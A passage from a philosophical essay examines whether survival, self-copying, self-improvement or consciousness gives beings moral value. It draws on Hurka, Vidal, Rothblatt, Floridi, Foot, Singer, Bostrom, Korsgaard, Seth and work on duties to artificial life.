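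Some perfectionists looked for capacities that only humans have. Fletcher, in *Perfectionist Theories of Well-Being*, points out that there may not be any, in which case humans would have no nature to develop. Hurka instead counts the properties that are essential to humans and that they have *as living things*. The second condition is meant to exclude trivial properties such as taking up space, which boulders also do. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, describes the remaining properties as certain physical capacities and theoretical and practical rationality. On this view, a person does better by becoming fitter, understanding more, or getting better at making and carrying out plans.

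Hurka's perfectionism gives people a reason to care about others, which Spinoza's striving did not. Haji (2010) explains in *Consequentialist Perfectionism* that, under its basic principle, each person should promote the greatest development of all humans. Hurka says he took a long time to see that perfectionism could take this form, since one might expect it to require each person to perfect herself.

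"Development" can mean becoming better or having become good. A student learning to read proofs is developing in the first sense, and a mathematician who has read them for thirty years is highly developed in the second. Under Hurka's theory, the mathematician's understanding can have value even if it has stopped increasing.

### A program that gets faster

Imagine a program that prints random numbers which nobody reads. In each generation it rewrites itself so that its successor does the same job in half the time. If the original takes an hour, the running time after n generations is

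T(n) = 3,600 / 2ⁿ seconds

If the hardware allows it, the tenth successor takes about 3.5 seconds and the twentieth about three thousandths of a second. Judged by speed, this looks like clear self-improvement. But if each version also uses twice as much memory as the one before, the programs are getting worse by the standard of memory use.

| Standard | Are the programs improving? |
|---|---|
| Running time | Yes |
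| Memory | No |
| Survival | Only if faster versions last longer |
| Number of copies | Only if faster versions make more of them |
| Knowledge | No, since nobody learns anything from random numbers |
| Well-being | Not as far as anyone knows |

Anyone who claims that the programs are valuable because they improve has to choose a standard of improvement and explain why it matters. Speed is useful when somebody wants a program's output, but nobody wants the output of these programs.

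Survival and copying are at least things that the program might do for itself. But if improving means getting better at surviving, self-persistence is what matters, and the mother spider and the lit candle are problems again. If it means getting better at copying, self-replication is what matters. Sol Spiegelman's viral RNA improved in this sense. After 74 transfers between test tubes, it had lost 83 per cent of its length and copied itself much faster, but it could no longer infect bacteria. Someone who has already rejected copying as a source of value has no reason to value the RNA more for getting better at it.

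Knowledge and well-being are more plausible standards because many people think they are good. If the program proved new theorems that people wanted to understand, and each generation proved more, its successors might well be worth having. But another program that could prove all of those theorems from the start would be worth at least as much, even if it never improved. The value would come from the knowledge, and improvement would be only one way to get that knowledge. The same would be true of well-being if the programs could feel and each generation were happier than the last.

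A defender of self-improvement might try to avoid choosing any outside standard by saying that a program is better when it has more power to improve further. Let Q(n) be the quality of generation n, and define it as how much better the next generation is:

Q(n) = Q(n+1) − Q(n)

It follows that Q(n+1) = 2Q(n), so quality doubles each time, but the definition doesn't fix the starting value. If the original has a quality of 1, its successors have 2, 4 and 8. If it has a quality of 0, they all have 0, and if it has a quality of −1, they have −2, −4 and −8. All three sequences fit the definition. The definition doesn't determine whether the programs are improving, staying worthless or getting worse, because it uses "better" to explain "better".

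One could avoid the circularity by measuring how many different goals a program could achieve. The writer Daniel Faggella makes growing powers central to his case for artificial successors. But powers can serve bad goals as well as good ones, and a list of everything a program could do does not show which of those things are worth doing.

### The perfectionist reply

Perfectionists have a better answer, because they take the standard for improvement from the kind of thing that is improving. According to *Prudential Perfectionism*, what is good for any being is to flourish as the kind of being it is, by developing and exercising its characteristic features. This explains why a cat's good differs from its owner's. A kitten that learns to stalk and pounce is getting better at being a cat. Getting better in this way is more than surviving, since a cat fed from tins might live as long without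 ever pouncing. The standard isn't circular either, because it comes from the kind of animal a cat is.

The reply works well for kittens but not for the program, which belongs to several kinds at once. It is improving as a number printer but getting worse as software meant to run on small computers. Nothing about the program itself seems to make one of these its real kind.

The reply is also hard to apply to lineages. Cats descend from animals that were not cats and could flourish as their own kind. Flourishing as a cat is a standard for cats, so we can't use it to show that the change from ancestor to cat was an improvement. A perfectionist could say that some kinds are higher than others because they can reason or understand more, but she would then be valuing reason and understanding wherever they occur rather than taking the standard from each kind.

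Even for individuals, it is unclear why developing one's nature should be good. If biologists discovered that cruelty is essential to human beings, few people would conclude that we ought to practise it. Philosophers call this the *wrong properties* objection. *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016) defends perfectionism against a version of it and against the complaint that the theory ignores pleasure. A perfectionist can reply, probably correctly, that cruelty isn't essential to us. But if she would reject cruelty even if it were, then being part of human nature is not enough to make a capacity worth developing.

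Spencer had a different objection to theories of perfection. He asked his readers to imagine that every step towards perfection brought more misery to oneself or others, and thought they would then stop calling it perfection. He overstated his case, because someone who learns a painful truth about her family may think it was worth knowing. It is much harder to believe that a whole life in which understanding and misery grew together would be good for the person living it.

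Perfectionists can explain what it means for a cat or a person to improve. But their best examples of value are capacities that people already admire, such as understanding, and these would still be valuable in someone who had always had them.

### Those who have stopped improving

A sixty-year-old piano tuner is as good at her job as she will ever be. She likes her work, sees her friends every week and has no plans to learn anything new. If improvement were the only source of value, her present life would have none, while her clumsy apprentice's life would have plenty because the apprentice is still improving.

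Suppose one woman's life rises from 2 to 8, by whatever standard matters, while another's stays at 8 throughout. If only the increase counts, the first life is worth 6 and the second is worth nothing. Stranger still, parents could make their daughter's life better by making her childhood worse, since a life that started at 1 and still reached 8 would be worth 7.

A more moderate view is that improvement adds value to a life that already has some. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that a life which begins badly and ends well can be better than one with the same good and bad moments in the opposite order, and many people agree. But on this view the moments have value apart from their order, so the tuner's life lacks at most some additional value.

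Most theories of growth can also accommodate her, though by relaxing the demand for growth. Spencer would count each further year of activity as more life, even if it were exactly as broad as the last. Guyau would value her teaching of an apprentice. In the traditional perfectionism that Gilabert discusses, exercising human capacities has value, as does developing them, and the tuner exercises hers every day. When her hearing begins to fail, a perfectionist can call that a loss without saying she was losing anything before. Nietzsche has the least to offer her. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* he despises the "last man", who wants only comfort, and he might have had a low opinion of how she spends her Fridays.

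The same question arises for a lineage that hardly changes. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same body plan for more than 400 million years, though each crab still grows and sheds its shell many times before it matures. If a crab's life has value, it is hard to see how having ancestors that lived in much the same way would reduce that value.

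## Accounts that combine survival, copying and growth

A horseshoe crab keeps itself alive, breeds and grows, and all of this seems good for it. So several writers base their accounts of value on more than one of these properties. They then have to explain what happens when a living thing can have one of them only by giving up another.

### How the properties conflict

The antechinus is a mouse-sized Australian marsupial. In their only breeding season, the males mate for hours at a time until stress hormones wreck their immune systems. Like the salmon, they die from reproducing, and all of them are dead before their young are born.

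A lineage can also improve at the expense of its members, as when bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance. In the smoky parts of nineteenth-century England, peppered moths went from mostly pale to mostly dark, although no individual moth changed colour. Birds ate more of the pale moths, which stood out against sooty bark, so the dark ones left more young.

Copying and improvement also conflict. Mutations are copying errors, and most are useless or harmful, but a lineage that copied itself perfectly would produce no new variation for selection to act on.

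### Vidal's fitness

Vidal's fitness, which covers survival, growth, development and reproduction, is the source of his other values, such as knowledge and cooperation. In *The Beginning and the End*, he calls actions good if they promote these values and bad if they suppress them. He describes fitness as a system's probability of continuing, and calculates it as

fitness = number of agents in the future / number of agents now

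This is strictly a ratio rather than a probability, since a colony of 100 bacteria that grows to 300 has a fitness of 3. But it shows how Vidal joins survival to copying. A group of 100 animals has a fitness of 1 if they all live for another year without breeding, or if they all die and leave 100 young. The ratio counts a survivor and a newborn equally, so it can't be used to settle a conflict between survival and copying. Growth affects the ratio only if it helps the animals to survive or breed.

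Vidal treats the conflict between survival and reproduction as a trade-off. Mice breed fast and die young, while elephants live long and have few calves, and either strategy can succeed in the right environment. He suggests adjusting the trade-off to the circumstances. But he admits that this advice would serve any purpose, good or bad, and that people must also decide whose fitness to promote, such as their own or their society's. He concludes that ethics also needs an idea of progress.

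Vidal claims that the ultimate good is for evolution to continue forever. This favours the lineage over its members. He argues that people who lived forever would hold evolution back, much as a plant would have if it could have stopped animals from evolving. He thinks people can accept their own deaths once they identify with evolution, and later with the whole cosmos. He presents these as higher stages of psychological development, though he grants that no psychological research supports them. Even if people did develop in this way, it wouldn't follow that they should. If a woman comes to care more about evolution than about her sister, calling the change a development assumes that evolution deserves more of her care.

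Evolution can't continue forever on Earth, because the Sun will die. Vidal therefore speculates that intelligent beings might one day make new universes, whose inhabitants would make more. He compares stars and galaxies to a body that dies, and the constants of physics to the genes it passes on. He favours reproduction over survival, but only because he expects each universe to run down. A single universe that could support evolution forever would achieve his ultimate good equally well.

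Suppose that one endless chain of universes contains mostly happy creatures and another mostly miserable ones. Evolution continues forever in both, so both fully achieve Vidal's ultimate good. He could still prefer the happy chain, because he says that for humans fitness includes well-being. But misery can help a creature survive, as pain often does, so well-being is a separate value that fitness as he calculates it doesn't include.

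Vidal thinks ethics can't avoid moving from facts to values. As an example of doing this well, he argues that we should promote biodiversity because humans need it. He asks who would challenge this, and hardly anyone would, because nearly everyone already believes that human needs matter. Parasitic Guinea worms need hosts, but few people conclude that we should provide them.

### Rothblatt's index

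Rothblatt, in *Vitology is Life*, also proposes a single number, which she intends for machines and software as well as organisms. Rothblatt is an entrepreneur who has written widely about technology and ethics. Her formula is

V = A × C × T

A stands for autonomy. It is the exponent when the estimated maximum number of decisions a being can make per second is written as a power of ten. C is the percentage of its time that the being spends sharing information by consent. T, for "transcendence", is the percentage it spends using information to improve the universe.

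For a human being, Rothblatt starts with 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections and able to fire 200 times a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This makes A equal to 16. She assumes, for illustration, that people share information by consent 50% of the time and spend 10% of their time improving the world, so V = 16 × 50 × 10 = 8,000.

| Being | A | C | T | V |
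|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 6 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| One person | 16 | 50 | 10 | 8,000 |
| Ten billion people together | 26 | 50 | 10 | 13,000 |
| Highest possible score | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Ten billion people score less than twice as much as one person, because multiplying the number of brains by ten only adds 1 to A. The index therefore can't measure total value, and Rothblatt uses it to rank beings. It also gives far more weight to conduct than to brainpower. Someone whose brain became ten times faster would go from 8,000 to 8,500, but she would go from 8,000 to 8,800 if she instead spent one more percentage point of her time improving the world.

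Rothblatt multiplies the three quantities, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. She defines consensual communication as an exchange in which each side expresses an idea and the other understands it. A newborn can't do this, so it scores zero for communication (C) and therefore zero overall (V).

None of the three quantities measures survival or copying. A person's score is the same whether she has a day or fifty years to live, and whether she has ten children or none. T concerns improvement of the universe, not of the being itself. Rothblatt says life is important for increasing justice, happiness and fairness. Conflicts among survival, copying and self-improvement don't arise in her formula because it uses these other values instead.

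Her case for protecting artificial beings relies on the same values. She argues that ending something that makes the world better makes the world worse for everyone, so there are valid moral reasons not to end it. This is a good reason to keep a helpful machine running, but it doesn't require the machine to have a good of its own. The reason would also no longer apply to a machine, or a person, that stopped making the world better.

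### Floridi's infosphere

Luciano Floridi extends moral concern much further than Vidal or Rothblatt. In *Information ethics* (1999), he presented his theory as a kind of environmental ethics for the *infosphere*, the environment made up of all information objects, which for him include everything that exists. A later chapter, *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, gives each object a "Spinozian right to persist" and a right to flourish by improving and enriching its existence. These rights extend to stars, stones, paintings and lost civilizations, so Floridi drops the distinction between self-persistence and merely lasting. He adds that the rights may be minimal and that other considerations can override them.

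Floridi reaches this position through *levels of abstraction*, his term for choices of which features to consider. He imagines overhearing three people discuss an object. Anne, a collector, mentions its anti-theft device and its single previous owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, says that the engine isn't the original one. Carole, an economist, talks about its market value and the price of spare parts. Each describes the same thing at a different level, and a listener still can't tell whether it is a car, a motorcycle or a plane.

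A level that leaves out more features covers more things. We can consider a woman called Mary as a particular person, as an animal or as a physical body. At the informational level, we consider only a thing's data and the rules for how it behaves. Floridi's example in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere* is a pawn in chess. Its colour, its position and the rules for how it moves and captures make it a pawn, so players who lose one can use a cork instead.

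Floridi then asks why moral concern should extend to all living things but no further. He thinks that excluding lifeless things relies on an arbitrary choice of level of abstraction, and that there may be no good reason to stop before including everything. But a description that leaves out a feature doesn't show that the feature is unimportant. A courier who records only the weight of parcels can describe a box of bricks and a kidney for transplant in the same terms, but it doesn't follow that weight is what makes the kidney matter. A biocentrist can say that drought is bad for an oak while nothing is bad for a stone, which is at least a reason to draw the line at life. Rafael Capurro's *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* makes a related objection to treating value as a basic category of what exists.

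Floridi calls the opposite of flourishing "entropy", by which he means any impoverishment of being. An object may cease to exist altogether, or it may lose some of its properties and become a different, poorer object. This isn't the entropy of physics. Keeping an oak alive increases the physical entropy of its surroundings, but Floridi doesn't ask anyone to fight thermodynamics. His four laws are:

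- 0. People ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere.
- 1. They ought to prevent it.
- 2. They ought to remove it.
- 3. They ought to promote the flourishing of information objects and of the whole infosphere.

In Floridi's ranking, breaking a lower-numbered law is worse. A vandal who slashes a painting breaks law 0, while a curator who could repair it but doesn't breaks only law 2. Floridi recognizes that most good actions cause some entropy, and he accepts them if they leave the infosphere better overall, so a gardener may pull up weeds. If something benefits one region of the infosphere but harms the whole, the whole takes priority.

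This settles whose good comes first, but not what makes the infosphere richer. A sculptor who carves a statue from a block of marble destroys the block, and someone has to judge whether the statue is worth more. A single object's right to persist in its present state can also conflict with its right to flourish, as when a caterpillar breaks down much of its body to become a butterfly. Floridi could say that this change enriches the caterpillar, because he thinks each thing has a right to develop in the way appropriate to its nature. That is plausible for caterpillars, but it is hard to say whether becoming a statue is appropriate to the nature of marble.

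Classing people and other things alike as information objects does not settle conflicts between them. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold stocks of the smallpox virus, and destroying them would permanently remove an information object. Floridi denies that people matter no more than stones or files, and says other levels of abstraction can bring in more human-centred values. Destroying the virus to protect people would rely on those values, since the virus and its possible victims are equally information objects.

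### Natural goodness

Some philosophers influenced by Aristotle have a fuller account of what is appropriate to a thing's nature, though it applies only to living things. In *The Representation of Life* (1995), Michael Thompson considers sentences like those in nature guides, such as "acorns grow into oaks". This sentence is true even though most acorns rot or are eaten, because it describes how oaks live rather than what happens to most acorns. Such sentences describe what Thompson calls a *life form*.

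In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot uses life forms to explain how an individual can be good or defective. Oaks need deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective too. For plants and animals, a feature sets a standard only if it has a role in how members of the life form develop, maintain themselves and reproduce. If the exact shade of an oak's bark makes no difference to any of this, an unusual shade is not a defect.

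Rosalind Hursthouse develops a similar view in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She judges plants by how well they are equipped for their own survival and the continuation of their species. For animals that can feel, she adds freedom from pain and the enjoyment characteristic of their kind, and for social animals, the good functioning of the group.

This account doesn't rank survival against reproduction in general, because their relation depends on the life form. Dying after the breeding season is no defect in a male antechinus, since it is part of the male's life cycle, but something would have gone wrong if a healthy young elephant died after mating once.

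Like perfectionism, the account can't show that a change in the kind itself is an improvement. The individuals that begin the change may even rate poorly by its standards. For example, in an unpolluted wood where peppered moths hide on pale bark, a dark moth is poorly equipped to survive, but its descendants may do best once soot darkens the trees.

Calling an oak good in this sense does not imply that the world needs more oaks. Foot follows Peter Geach, who pointed out that the meaning of "good", like that of "big", often depends on the noun it describes. A big flea is still a small animal. Similarly, a doctor can recognize that a guinea worm in perfect condition is a good guinea worm and still want to eradicate the species, without contradicting herself.

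Reproduction is one of the standards of natural goodness, so an oak that never produces acorns is defective. But a fertile oak doesn't become a better oak when the number of oaks in the valley doubles. The standard also can't be used to judge whether the oak's life form is itself good, because it only compares individuals with their form. Someone can therefore accept natural goodness and reject step 4 of the five-step argument, which says that there is reason to want more bearers of a property.

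Human beings are the hardest case. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, and the mothers then breed again sooner. A lion that does this may be sound by the standard of reproduction. Foot and Hursthouse would not call a man good for killing his stepchildren, even if doing so left him with more descendants.

Foot and Hursthouse argue that humans differ from other animals because humans can act for reasons. Foot says that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have them need not be, because a person's work, for example, can give her a good reason. Hursthouse says that the characteristic human way of living is any way that people can rightly see as good. The word "rightly" is important because facts about survival and reproduction can't show which reasons are good.

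Hursthouse thinks people have to assess their values from within an ethical outlook they already hold, though facts about human life can still count against that outlook. If a supposed virtue regularly made people ill, miserable or unable to live together, that would be a reason to doubt that it was a virtue. A community of celibate nuns could pass this test by caring for the sick and living contentedly together, even though none of them left descendants.

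## Whether consciousness explains the value better

The nuns enjoy their evenings together, and they would be unhappy if someone broke up the convent. A sentientist thinks their lives matter because they can feel such things. Staying healthy or learning something new may make a nun's life go better, but on this view nobody would have a moral reason to care about either if she were not conscious.

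### The objection to step 3

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that only a being with interests can have rights. He thought interests come from desires and aims, and that a being with no awareness has neither. A council that passes a law to protect an old bridge does so for the people who use or admire it. Feinberg treated plants in much the same way. He accepted that a tree needs sun and water, but compared this to a car's need for oil, because he thought people decide what both are for.

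The comparison fails for wild oaks if Moosavi is right that their roots serve the tree itself. But a sentientist doesn't need the comparison, because she can agree with Basl that an oak has a good of its own and that this good gives nobody a reason to act.

Peter Singer's version, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), compares a stone with a mouse. Kicking a stone along the road does it no harm, because nothing we do can affect its welfare. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked, because it will suffer. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer treats trees like the stone. We can try to imagine what drowning is like for a possum, he says, but there is nothing it is like for a tree to die from flooded roots.

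Singer's argument assumes that an event can't matter morally for a being's sake unless it matters *to* that being. Drought matters to an oak in the sense that the oak does worse, but the oak doesn't mind. Singer's argument requires that the being mind, and a biocentrist such as Taylor denies that moral reasons depend on this. The objection therefore doesn't refute step 3, but it makes the step much harder to defend, because anyone who accepts the step has to explain why people should care about a loss that nobody will ever notice, including the being that incurs it.

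### Patients, sailors and the last tree

Goodpaster replied to Feinberg that feeling probably evolved because it helps animals stay alive. Pain makes a mouse pull its paw away from a thorn, for example. He argued that if feeling exists for the sake of life, it would be odd to say that feeling counts and life doesn't. He may well be right about evolution, but a thing's original purpose need not be what makes it valuable. A cellar dug to store turnips can now be worth visiting because it houses a jazz club.

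Varner argued that interests don't depend on desires, because sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it. This shows that people can have an interest in something they have never thought of. But scurvy also made the sailors' gums bleed and their old wounds reopen, and they certainly minded that. If they hadn't suffered, it would be no clearer that they had an interest in vitamin C than that an oak has interests.

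Unconscious patients are a better test. A man under general anaesthetic feels nothing, yet a surgeon who stole one of his kidneys would wrong him. Sentientists can accept this, because they count any being that is capable of experience, and the man will wake up. If brain damage had ended all possibility of experience, but his heart went on beating and his cuts went on healing for years, most people would think that nurses should still treat him with respect. But most people also think an undertaker should treat a corpse with respect, although a corpse does not maintain itself. The person's earlier wishes and their family's feelings would explain both judgements.

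Suppose a woman must choose whether to die tonight or to lose consciousness permanently tonight and die in ten years. Many people in her place would be indifferent, apart from the burden on their relatives. This suggests that ten years of bodily self-maintenance would be worth nothing to her. A biocentrist can reply that the unconscious organism still has a good, even if the woman is gone. If so, she would probably not have given up one waking day to protect that good.

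In Robin Attfield's version of the last-man case, from *The Good of Trees* (1981), the man cuts down the last elm, a healthy tree that could have spread. Many people object to this too, and a sentientist can't point to anyone he harms. She could say that he shows a bad character. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024) that harming something without moral standing might be wrong because it expresses a vice. But she then has to explain why felling the elm is vicious if it harms nobody.

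Many people would object almost as much if the man smashed the last violin, though few of them think a violin has a good of its own. Hardly anyone objects if he wipes the mould off his last loaf, even though mould maintains itself just as the elm does. The objection to destroying the elm therefore seems to depend more on beauty or rarity than on self-maintenance, and it gives little support to biocentrism. It is still a problem for sentientists who think that only experience has value. Someone who believes the world is worse without the elm, when nobody is left to miss it, must think that something besides experience has value.

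Witkowski and Schwitzgebel raise a similar question about microbes on another planet, which people would not kill as casually as they kill bacteria on Earth. The microbes' scientific usefulness may fully explain this reluctance. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think it not unreasonable to hold that the microbes would also have intrinsic value, perhaps because they would be unique, complex and remarkable. Value of that kind would be a reason to save the population, but hardly a reason to spare any one microbe among billions.

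### Cases that separate the properties

Persistence, replication and improvement usually occur in creatures that also feel, so it is hard to tell which of these we are responding to. The following cases separate them:

- A machine on an asteroid mines metal and builds copies of itself. It feels nothing, never repairs itself, and its copies are no better than the original.
- A woman cannot have children.
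- An imaginary creature loves music and hates the cold but does not care whether it survives. Machines do all the work of keeping its body going.
- An old dog enjoys its walks and will never learn anything new.

The table shows whether each of them matters if only the property at the top of the column gives a being moral standing.

| Case | Self-persistence | Self-replication | Self-improvement | Consciousness |
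|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying machine | No | Yes | No | No |
| Woman who cannot have children | Yes | No, unless dividing cells count | Only while she is improving | Yes |
| Creature indifferent to survival | No | Only if it breeds | Only if it is improving | Yes |
| Dog that never improves | Yes | Only if it breeds | No | Yes |

Almost everyone would agree that the woman, the indifferent creature and the dog matter. If they do, then replication, self-maintenance and self-improvement are each unnecessary for a being to matter. But this doesn't show that consciousness is *necessary*. A biocentrist can say that feeling is one ground of moral standing and self-maintenance is another. We can test that claim only by considering things that feel nothing, and people disagree about whether those matter. Few would see a reason to protect the asteroid machine for its own sake, but more would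 see a reason to protect an oak for its own sake.

Sentientists also disagree about which kind of consciousness counts. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a version of Spock who sees, thinks and makes rational decisions but never feels pleasure or pain. Someone could wrong this Spock if consciousness is enough, but not if only pleasure and pain matter. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel point out that the difference could be important for artificial beings, because it might be possible to build one that is conscious but cannot feel pleasure or pain.

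People also disagree about whether it would be wrong to painlessly kill the creature that does not care to survive, though it would clearly be wrong to leave it in the cold. If death is bad because it takes away future pleasures, then death is bad for this creature, which would lose its music whether it minds or not. In *The "Life" of the Mind*, Harris holds that people give their lives value by wanting to go on living, or by not choosing to give life up. The indifferent creature has not chosen to give life up, so its life seems to qualify under Harris's wording, though only barely.

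Harris uses "person" in John Locke's sense, to mean a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times. He argues that such a being need not be alive in the biological sense. A machine that became self-conscious would be a person, even if its owner could switch it off for a year and then on again. Harris also denies that a life is worth more because it will last longer. Anyone who wants to live suffers the same injustice if someone cuts their life short, whether at 7, 17 or 70.

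Harris's account explains why killing a machine person could be wrong without supposing that it metabolizes or has offspring. It works less well for people whose wish to live comes and goes. A man with depression may want to die on Monday and be glad on Friday to be alive. His life seems to have been worth saving on Monday, whatever he wanted then. Harris could count only settled wishes, but that would give less weight to what a person wants at the time. Mice may not think of themselves as lasting through time, so on Harris's account the wrong of hurting a mouse must have some other basis.

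### A future with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two futures in which agents rather like the asteroid machine win. In both, minds run as software and could copy themselves so quickly that their numbers would soon outgrow the supply of computing power. The minds that used that power most productively would leave the most copies.

In the first future, minds save resources by buying skills they used to have. A mind that seldom does arithmetic can hire a specialist program when it needs one. As minds hand over more of their functions, there may eventually be no conscious beings left to enjoy the remarkable things the economy still produces.

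In the second future, the agents may still be conscious, but they do nothing except work. Bostrom suggests that humour, art and play may have evolved partly because they show off a person's abilities in ways that are hard to fake. Software agents might prove their abilities more easily, for instance by taking a test. Agents that still spent time on jokes would then lose out to those that didn't.

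Bostrom presents these futures as possibilities and does not predict them. They depend on several assumptions:

- Minds can copy themselves cheaply, and the copies inherit their traits.
- Competition is unrestrained, and the population grows until resources are scarce.
- Consciousness, or the enjoyment of life, costs something and doesn't pay for itself in competition.
- Nobody has the power to change the conditions under which agents compete.

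The third assumption is the most uncertain. Perhaps high intelligence requires consciousness, in which case selection would preserve consciousness. But this would prevent only the first future. Selection might still favour conscious but miserable minds, since fear can motivate work as well as pleasure can. Plentiful resources would also help, because agents would then have time for hobbies, but only until the population grew enough to use up the surplus.

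Bostrom's remedy is to remove the fourth assumption. He thinks changing which agents succeed might require a *singleton*, a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It could, for example, tax agents that only copy themselves and subsidize those that live well. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, but it would have to prevent internal challenges and have no serious external competitors. The remedy is therefore risky, because a bad singleton might be very hard to remove.

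The first future would be a great success by Vidal's calculation of fitness, because there would be far more agents than there are now. Most people would find it appalling, or at best empty. This reaction is strong evidence that copying or growth is not enough to make a future good. The second future is a warning to sentientists too, because beings that can suffer may have moral standing and still lead lives nobody would want.

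### Animals that feel how they are doing

Some philosophers think that self-maintenance and feeling matter together. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, a summary of her book on what people owe to other animals, Korsgaard (2022) starts from Aristotle's idea that an organism's function is to survive and reproduce. Whatever keeps a thing able to perform its function well is *functionally good* for it, as sharpening is for a knife. A *final good* is an end of action. Korsgaard argues that final goods came into the world with animals, because animals function partly by pursuing what is functionally good for them.

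A thirsty antelope, for example, wants water and goes to find it. She is a conscious self, and her own condition matters to her. Korsgaard concludes that the antelope's good is to function well, and that since functioning well is essentially the same as her life, life itself is her good. An oak also functions well or badly, but it has no final good. Korsgaard can therefore accept step 2 for the oak in the thin sense that also applies to knives, and reserve for animals the sense that supports step 3.

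Korsgaard's argument for step 3 comes from Kant. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021) that it starts from what people commit themselves to when they act for reasons. She thinks they can't act on a motive without endorsing it as an adequate justification, and that this involves treating what they seek as absolutely good. In her view, people treat their own good this way simply because they are creatures for whom things can be good or bad. Other animals are such creatures too, so she concludes that people must also treat the good of animals as absolutely valuable.

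This is a better appeal to consistency than Schweitzer's, because an antelope, unlike a bacterium, plausibly feels something like the concern that people start from. But the argument's first step is doubtful, since a woman can drink a glass of water because she is thirsty without supposing that her drinking is absolutely good.

Pleasure raises another difficulty. For Korsgaard, pleasure is partly a perception of what is good for an animal, and feeling it on the right occasions is part of functioning well. Rats will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which doesn't nourish them. On her account, their pleasure seems to be a kind of mistake, though many sentientists would count it as good while it lasts. Pain is harder for her account to explain. Korsgaard can say that nerve pain that continues long after an injury has healed is a malfunction, but the pain would surely be just as bad if it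 turned out to have a useful function.

Reproduction also fits awkwardly into a creature's good. Spaying a cat removes part of the function that Korsgaard attributes to organisms, but may help the cat live longer. Most owners judge the operation by the cat's health and comfort, and do not think she is worse off for having no kittens.

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard allows that a machine could count as an animal if it were conscious and its feelings guided it towards its own functional good. But her view doesn't support replacing existing animals with others that do better. She argues that changing animals' natures extensively does them no good, because it amounts to replacing them with different animals. She likens moving one community out to make room for a more "morally tractable" one to gentrification.

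### Whether feeling depends on staying alive

Life and feeling may be even more closely connected. Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The neurologist Antonio Damasio has long held the related view that feelings register how well a body is regulating itself.

Seth begins with the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they fail. On this theory, what a person sees is her brain's best guess about what caused the signals from her eyes. Her brain makes similar guesses about her heart and other organs, but mainly to control them. A prediction about blood pressure, for example, can serve as a target that the body then acts to reach. Seth thinks this explains why a visual experience presents an object in space, while an emotion,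 which is about how well the body is staying alive, feels good or bad.

On the argument so far, a robot that regulated its own battery might qualify. But Seth adds that regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. Even the firing of a neuron may partly serve to prevent harmful chemicals from building up inside it. A computer's program can be separated from the chips that run it. If no such separation is possible in a brain, copying its "program" into silicon might leave out something that feeling requires.

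Seth also points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. But a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess, so a simulation is sometimes the real thing. Whether a simulated mind would be conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like rain or chess. Those who think the right computation is enough for consciousness think it is like chess, and Seth gives reasons to doubt them without claiming to prove them wrong. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, a machine could have them without being alive.

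If Seth is right, persistence matters in the way that oxygen matters to a person, as a condition of having experiences. It doesn't follow that self-maintenance has value in things that feel nothing, and Seth allows that some living things may feel nothing. His view also rules out one kind of non-living person that Harris's view might include, a self-conscious program on an ordinary computer. But Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon, so a machine that was enough like a living thing might still be conscious.

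### Duties to artificial life

Nobody can yet say for certain whether such a machine would feel anything, but someone may build one anyway. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend a "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle", under which people should not create artificial intelligences when it is unclear whether they would deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings. The policy would prevent a terrible mistake, but it could also rule out a great deal of research, because on some theories of consciousness fairly simple systems may already be conscious, and on others no artificial system ever will be.

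Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think that someone who creates a being with moral standing may owe it more than a stranger would. They compare the maker to a parent or a pet's owner. Like a child, an artificial creature would not have agreed in advance to depend on its maker. This seems right, but it applies only to beings that already have moral standing, so a watchmaker has no such duty to a watch.

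They also consider the suggestion that a software organism is worth less because its owner can easily copy or replace it. They find this troubling, since an employer might reason the same way about workers whose skills are common. That would be a bad inference about workers even if exact copies of a program added little value, because two workers with the same skills have different lives to lose.

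Witkowski and Schwitzgebel do not rule out duties to artificial life that feels nothing. Such life might have goals and might thrive or fail, as natural organisms do. It might also be beautiful or awe-inspiring, or carry on the spirit of the people who designed it. An appeal to beauty would explain why someone should hesitate before destroying the only artificial ecosystem of its kind, but not before destroying a drab synthetic microbe with a billion duplicates, even if the microbe maintained itself as well as any natural one.

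## Whether more life is better

Suppose people do owe something to a drab synthetic microbe, so that killing it for no reason would be slightly wrong. Step 4 of the five-step argument moves from reasons to look after living things to reasons to have more of them, so it implies that two billion duplicates of the microbe would be better than one billion. The forester could respect her oak without wanting a valley full of oaks, so she can consistently reject this step, though she may be wrong to do so.

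### Sacred and incremental value

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), a book about abortion and euthanasia, Dworkin distinguishes two ways in which something can be valuable for its own sake. It is *incrementally* valuable if more of it is always better, as many people think about knowledge. It is *sacred* if people must not destroy it once it exists, even if they don't want more of it. Dworkin would have been appalled if someone had destroyed a painting by Tintoretto, but he didn't wish that Tintoretto had painted more. An atheist can hold things sacred in this sense.

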